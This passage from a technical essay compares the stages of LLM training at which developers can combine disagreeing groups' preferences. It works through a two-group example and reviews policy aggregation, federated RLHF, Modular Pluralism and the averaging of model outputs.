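The Habermas Machine combines people's views after its models have finished training, while a public constitution combines them before training starts. Wu and Bodhwani sort methods into three kinds, according to whether information about preferences enters through the prompt, the model's parameters or a step that composes the output. Dividing the process more finely gives seven places where a developer can combine views:

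| Place | Information about disagreement that is lost | Who can inspect the choice | Can the standard training code stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Principles that fail the vote, and how people would trade one principle off against another | Anyone, if the developer publishes the votes and the wording | Yes |
| Labels | How many people dissented and who they were, if only the majority's label survives | Anyone who has the individual labels | Yes |
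| Reward scores | Which group scored a response low, once the scores become one number | The developer, who sets the rule and can record each group's score | Yes, with one added step before policy optimisation |
| Policies or parameters | Each group's separate behaviour, once the models become one | The developer sees the mixing weights but has to test the merged model to learn their effect | Yes for each group's model, but merging is a new step |
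| Text generation | Little inside the system, though each user sees only the blended text | The developer, who can record each model's contribution | Yes, but the code that serves replies changes |
| Final output | Whatever the summary or selection leaves out | Users, if the service shows them the separate contributions | Yes |
| Assignment of users to different models | Disagreement within each group | Users, if they know which model they have and can switch | Yes for separate models, often not for one model that adapts |

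A later stage of training can't recover views that an earlier one discarded. If the developer keeps only majority labels, no rule for combining reward scores will recover the views of the thirty parents who wanted to check the phone. Combining views well at one stage doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Halpern and colleagues point out that even if a reward model has good properties as a voting rule, the policy it produces may not have them.

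The stage of training at which views are combined also limits who can take part. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable for training. People could in principle rank neural networks by their parameters, but that would be neither natural nor informative. They can judge principles and replies much more easily. What people judge can also differ from what the rule for combining their views selects. For example, annotators might compare single replies while the rule chooses how often the model gives each one.

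### Two groups and three answers

Suppose two groups of equal size are choosing among three answers. Group 1 values A at 1, B at 0 and C at 0.7. Group 2 values A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.7. The result depends heavily on where the developer combines their views:

| Place and method | What the model says | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, with everybody's choices pooled | Whatever the reference policy said (here, each answer a third of the time) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
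| Labels, keeping the majority's choice, with one extra annotator in group 1 | A | 1 | 0 |
| Reward scores, averaged | C | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Two separately trained models, one picked at random for each reply | A half the time, B half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A separate model for each group | A to group 1, B to group 2 | 1 | 1 |

Combining views in the labels works badly here because group 1 ranks the answers A, C, B and group 2 ranks them B, C, A. If people always choose the answer they prefer, every pair splits 50–50, all three answers get equal reward scores, and training doesn't change the model. The comparisons don't show that both groups like C almost as much as their favourite.

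Averaging the reward scores finds C, but it needs a common scale, and tripling group 1's scores would make A win.

Mixing the two trained models loses C because training on each group's preferences has already replaced it with an answer that group likes better. Averaging the models' parameters, as in rewarded soups, might do better or worse than 0.5 and would need to be tested.

When people vote on written principles, the outcome depends on the voting method. If people approve every principle that leads to an answer worth at least 0.5 to them, everyone approves the principle behind C and half approve each of the others. If they can name only their favourite, nobody names the principle behind C.

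Separate models satisfy both groups best, and *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) proves a general version of this for a choice between two alternatives. Let $z_u$ be the probability that user $u$ prefers the first alternative. A system that must make the same choice for everyone satisfies at most a share $\max(\mathbb{E}[z_u],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[z_u])$ of users. A system that knows each $z_u$ and can choose separately for each user satisfies a share $\mathbb{E}[\max(z_u,\, 1-z_u)]$, which is never smaller. For the choice between A and B, these shares are 50% and 100%.

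The theorem assumes that each user's preferences are known. In the example, separate models outperform the shared compromise only if the developer assigns more than 70% of users to the right model. The theorem also gives no weight to having a shared answer, which matters if the two groups have to act together, for example to agree on a school's phone policy.

Building one model that adapts to each user can require new training code. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, scores each response relative to others in the same batch. (The "group" in its name is this batch, not a group of people.) *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that this often discards useful information when users' rewards differ. Its modified algorithm compares each reward with past rewards from the user's preference cluster.

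### Voting over policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia combine views at the level of policies without comparing different people's reward scores. They treat every possible policy as a candidate in an election. If a model can give three answers, A, B and C, a policy is the percentage of the time it gives each one, so the possible policies fill a triangle with "always A", "always B" and "always C" at its corners. When an agent moves through many situations, the policies fill a shape with more dimensions, where each point represents how often the agent takes each action in each situation.

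Voting rules usually count how many candidates a person ranks below a given one. There are infinitely many policies, so Alamdari and colleagues instead measure the share of the shape's volume that the person ranks below a given policy. Groups 1 and 2 each prefer "always C" to 70% of the triangle, but prefer an even mix of A and B to only 36% of it. Tripling group 1's scores changes none of these figures, because it doesn't change which policies the group prefers.

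One of their rules uses these shares directly. A policy is $q$-quantile fair if every person likes it at least as much as a share $q$ of all policies. They prove that some policy always reaches $q = 1/e$, about 37%, regardless of how many people there are or how much they disagree. The policy at the shape's centre of gravity always reaches this level, because a 1960s theorem of Branko Grünbaum's implies that any flat cut through that point leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. But that policy is chosen without using anyone's preferences, so their algorithm searches for the highest achievable $q$. It tries a value, checks whether any policy satisfies everyone at that level, and raises the value if one does or lowers it if none does. In the example it ends at 70% with "always C".

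Another rule, the proportional veto core, gives each coalition a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition with 30% of the people can block a policy if all its members prefer more than 70% of the possible policies to it. In the example of the hundred parents, the thirty can block always advising parents to leave the phone alone, because they consider it the worst possible policy. The seventy can block always suggesting that they go through it together, because they prefer 37.5% of the policies to that one and their threshold is only 30%. Under the remaining policies, about 72% to 89% of replies suggest going through the phone together and the rest suggest leaving it alone.

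Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules on a simulated inspector who can monitor one of five warehouses at a time. Each person cared about particular warehouses, and the researchers put people's penalties for incidents on different scales. The table shows inequality in satisfaction, measured by the Gini index, where 0 means everyone is equally satisfied.

| Rule | 5 people, one warehouse each | 10 people, random sets of warehouses |
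|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Highest reward for the worst-off person | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda count over policies | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Highest $q$ | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The highest total came from almost ignoring one person. But the design favours rules that ignore scale, because the researchers drew the scales at random and removed them before measuring satisfaction. If a person's larger numbers meant that an accident would hurt that person more, ignoring scale would be a loss.

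Near-duplicate answers can change the result, as they do in standard reward modelling. If the developer adds a reworded copy of A to the three answers, "always C" beats only 49% of the policies for group 1 but 91% for group 2, so the search for the highest $q$ moves towards A, although nobody's views have changed. Alamdari and colleagues tested the method with 243 states, 6 actions and at most 10 people, and they say that going beyond thousands of each needs better algorithms. For now, policy aggregation is a way to see what combining views without a common scale would involve, and it replaces the standard training code instead of extending it.

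### Scores from groups that keep their own data

Federated training keeps each group's data on that group's own computers. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, used it to compare rules for combining reward scores. Each country in a set of international opinion surveys counted as one group, and training repeated three steps:

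1. A central server has a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, answer survey questions by ranking the options or predicting what percentage of people choose each.
2. Each country scores the answers with a local model that predicts how its own people would respond.
3. The server combines the countries' scores into one and updates the language model by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The server can use the average score, the lowest or the highest. Srewa and colleagues also propose an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far:

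$$R = \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g} e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big), \qquad \alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}$$

Here $r_g$ is the current score from country $g$, $h_g$ is its past score, and $n$ is the number of countries. A country with a past score of 0.4 gets about seven times the weight of one with 0.6. When the scores are nearly equal, the rule uses the plain average.

The table gives results for the ranking task when training rewarded the model for putting options in the right positions, with more credit for the top ones. A perfect ranking scores 1.

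| Rule | Average score | Score for the worst-served country | Evenness (1 = identical scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Lowest | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Highest | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Every rule improved on the starting point. Srewa and colleagues conclude that the adaptive rule is the fairest, and here it had the highest average and the most even scores. But the plain average did slightly better for the worst-served country, and using the lowest score, which is meant to protect that country, did worst for it. Their discussion says the adaptive rule scored 0.61 for the worst-served country, but their table lists 0.61 as the average and 0.45 for the worst-served. When they trained with two other ranking rewards, following the highest score gave the most even results on this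 same measure. The differences are small and inconsistent, so the experiment is better evidence that all four rules work than that any one is best.

Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that their survey data may make it relatively easy to satisfy many groups at once, which could explain why the rules differed so little. A harder test would use questions that countries answer in opposing ways.

The set-up combines scores with little new code, since only one function on the server changes. The server's operator can also see which countries gave a response a low score. However, nobody outside a country can check that its local model represents its people, and a country of one million counts as much as a country of one billion.

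### Community models that feed a main model

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) leaves the main model's training untouched and combines views when a user asks a question. Its designers fine-tuned six copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral 7B, on news or social media posts with a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning slant. Each of these community models writes a comment on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways:

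- For Overton pluralism, the main model reads all the comments and summarises them in one reply.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its reply on that.
- For distributional pluralism, it answers once for each comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities, using weights such as each community's share of the population.

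The method works with a commercial model whose parameters are private, although the distributional version needs access to the model's probabilities. It brought models' answers closer to national survey results, reducing the average Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.435 to 0.316 for ChatGPT and from 0.322 to 0.286 for the chat version of LLaMA 2 13B.

The benefits varied by country. On average, the distance fell by 25.8% for the United States and 9.3% for Nigeria. The designers connect this difference to their use of mainly American and Western text. For the pretrained LLaMA 2 13B, the distance for Nigeria rose from 0.274 to 0.296. Adding one community model trained on text about African culture reduced the distance for African countries by an average of 6.7%, without making the answers for other countries worse. A developer who notices such gaps can therefore reduce some of them without retraining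 the main model.

The main model also has considerable influence over what users read. On average, only 51.2% of the community models' comments supported any sentence in the final reply, and 33.8% of the reply's sentences came from none of the comments. The reply can therefore leave out a community's views even when that community has its own model.

Jo objects that the method assumes each community model represents its population well, a strong assumption that is hard to test. A model trained on left-leaning news reflects what those outlets publish, and their readers may think differently. Wu and Bodhwani add that no choice of weights can restore a view missing from all the component models. They also warn that the effect of equal weights depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If the developer splits group 1 into mothers and fathers and gives the three models equal weight,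 group 1's influence rises from a half to two-thirds.

### Averaging probabilities or their logarithms

Systems that mix models during text generation have to choose what to average. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often and $\beta = 0.1$. Group 1's model then gives A in 95% of replies and C in 5%, while group 2's model gives B in 95% and C in 5%. Averaging the two models' probabilities gives A 48%, B 48% and C 5%, so each group gets an average value of 0.51.

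The developer could instead average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale them to add up to one. This gives C 79% and the other two answers 11% each, and each group gets 0.66. The exact solution of the training objective explains the difference:

$$\sqrt{\pi_1(y)\,\pi_2(y)} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{r_1(y)+r_2(y)}{2}}$$

The right-hand side is the policy a developer would get by averaging the groups' rewards before training. Combining the groups' models after training can therefore produce the same policy, provided each model still assigns C an accurate small probability. The equation holds for whole replies, but systems that mix models one token at a time only approximate it for longer text.

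The right average depends on the target. Averaging the logarithms suits a developer who wants a compromise, while averaging the probabilities suits one who wants to match how many people hold each view. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists steering during generation, merging specialised models and conditioning on a group's preferences as ways to produce outputs that reflect a specified user, group or trade-off, so someone still has to choose that target.

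### Early or late

The argument for combining views early is that the later training steps can stay the same. Once a vote has produced a list of principles, the developer trains one model with methods that already work and runs one set of safety tests on it. The public can read the principles and object to them before training starts.

This makes the pipeline target-agnostic in the procedural sense for almost any group, but partly because the target looks like one person's list of principles or labels by the time training begins. Good performance shows that training works for that target, but premise 2 is still in doubt because the target may not express what the group wanted. For example, when the developer pooled the two groups' labels, training worked as designed, but neither group's preferences had any effect.

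Combining views late lets a developer change the weights after a complaint, or add a community, without retraining every model. As with weighted sums of rewards, this is closer to being target-agnostic in the neutrality sense, and the developer can also offer users a different choice. An and Du warn that violations can go unnoticed when fairness is only one term in a training loss. Explicit weights at least give an auditor something to check.

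But the views of a minority within a group can still be lost, and performance can differ between groups, as it did for the United States and Nigeria. Training for an individual also doesn't involve the final mixing step. Late methods often require a record of who gave which answer. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) tries to remove that requirement by learning a shared set of preference directions from anonymous feedback. The developer can then use these directions to adapt a policy to individual users.

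The strongest reason against waiting to combine views is that training a separate model for each group can lose responses they would both accept, even if it preserves their disagreements. Both groups would have accepted C, but neither group's model was likely to suggest it. For a shared default, it therefore seems best to keep a separate reward score for each group until just before policy optimisation. The developer can then find compromises, see which group loses from each response, and train one model with nearly standard code. This requires a defensible way to compare the groups' scores. A developer without one may do better to combine views in the written principles, where people can at least read and dispute the wording.
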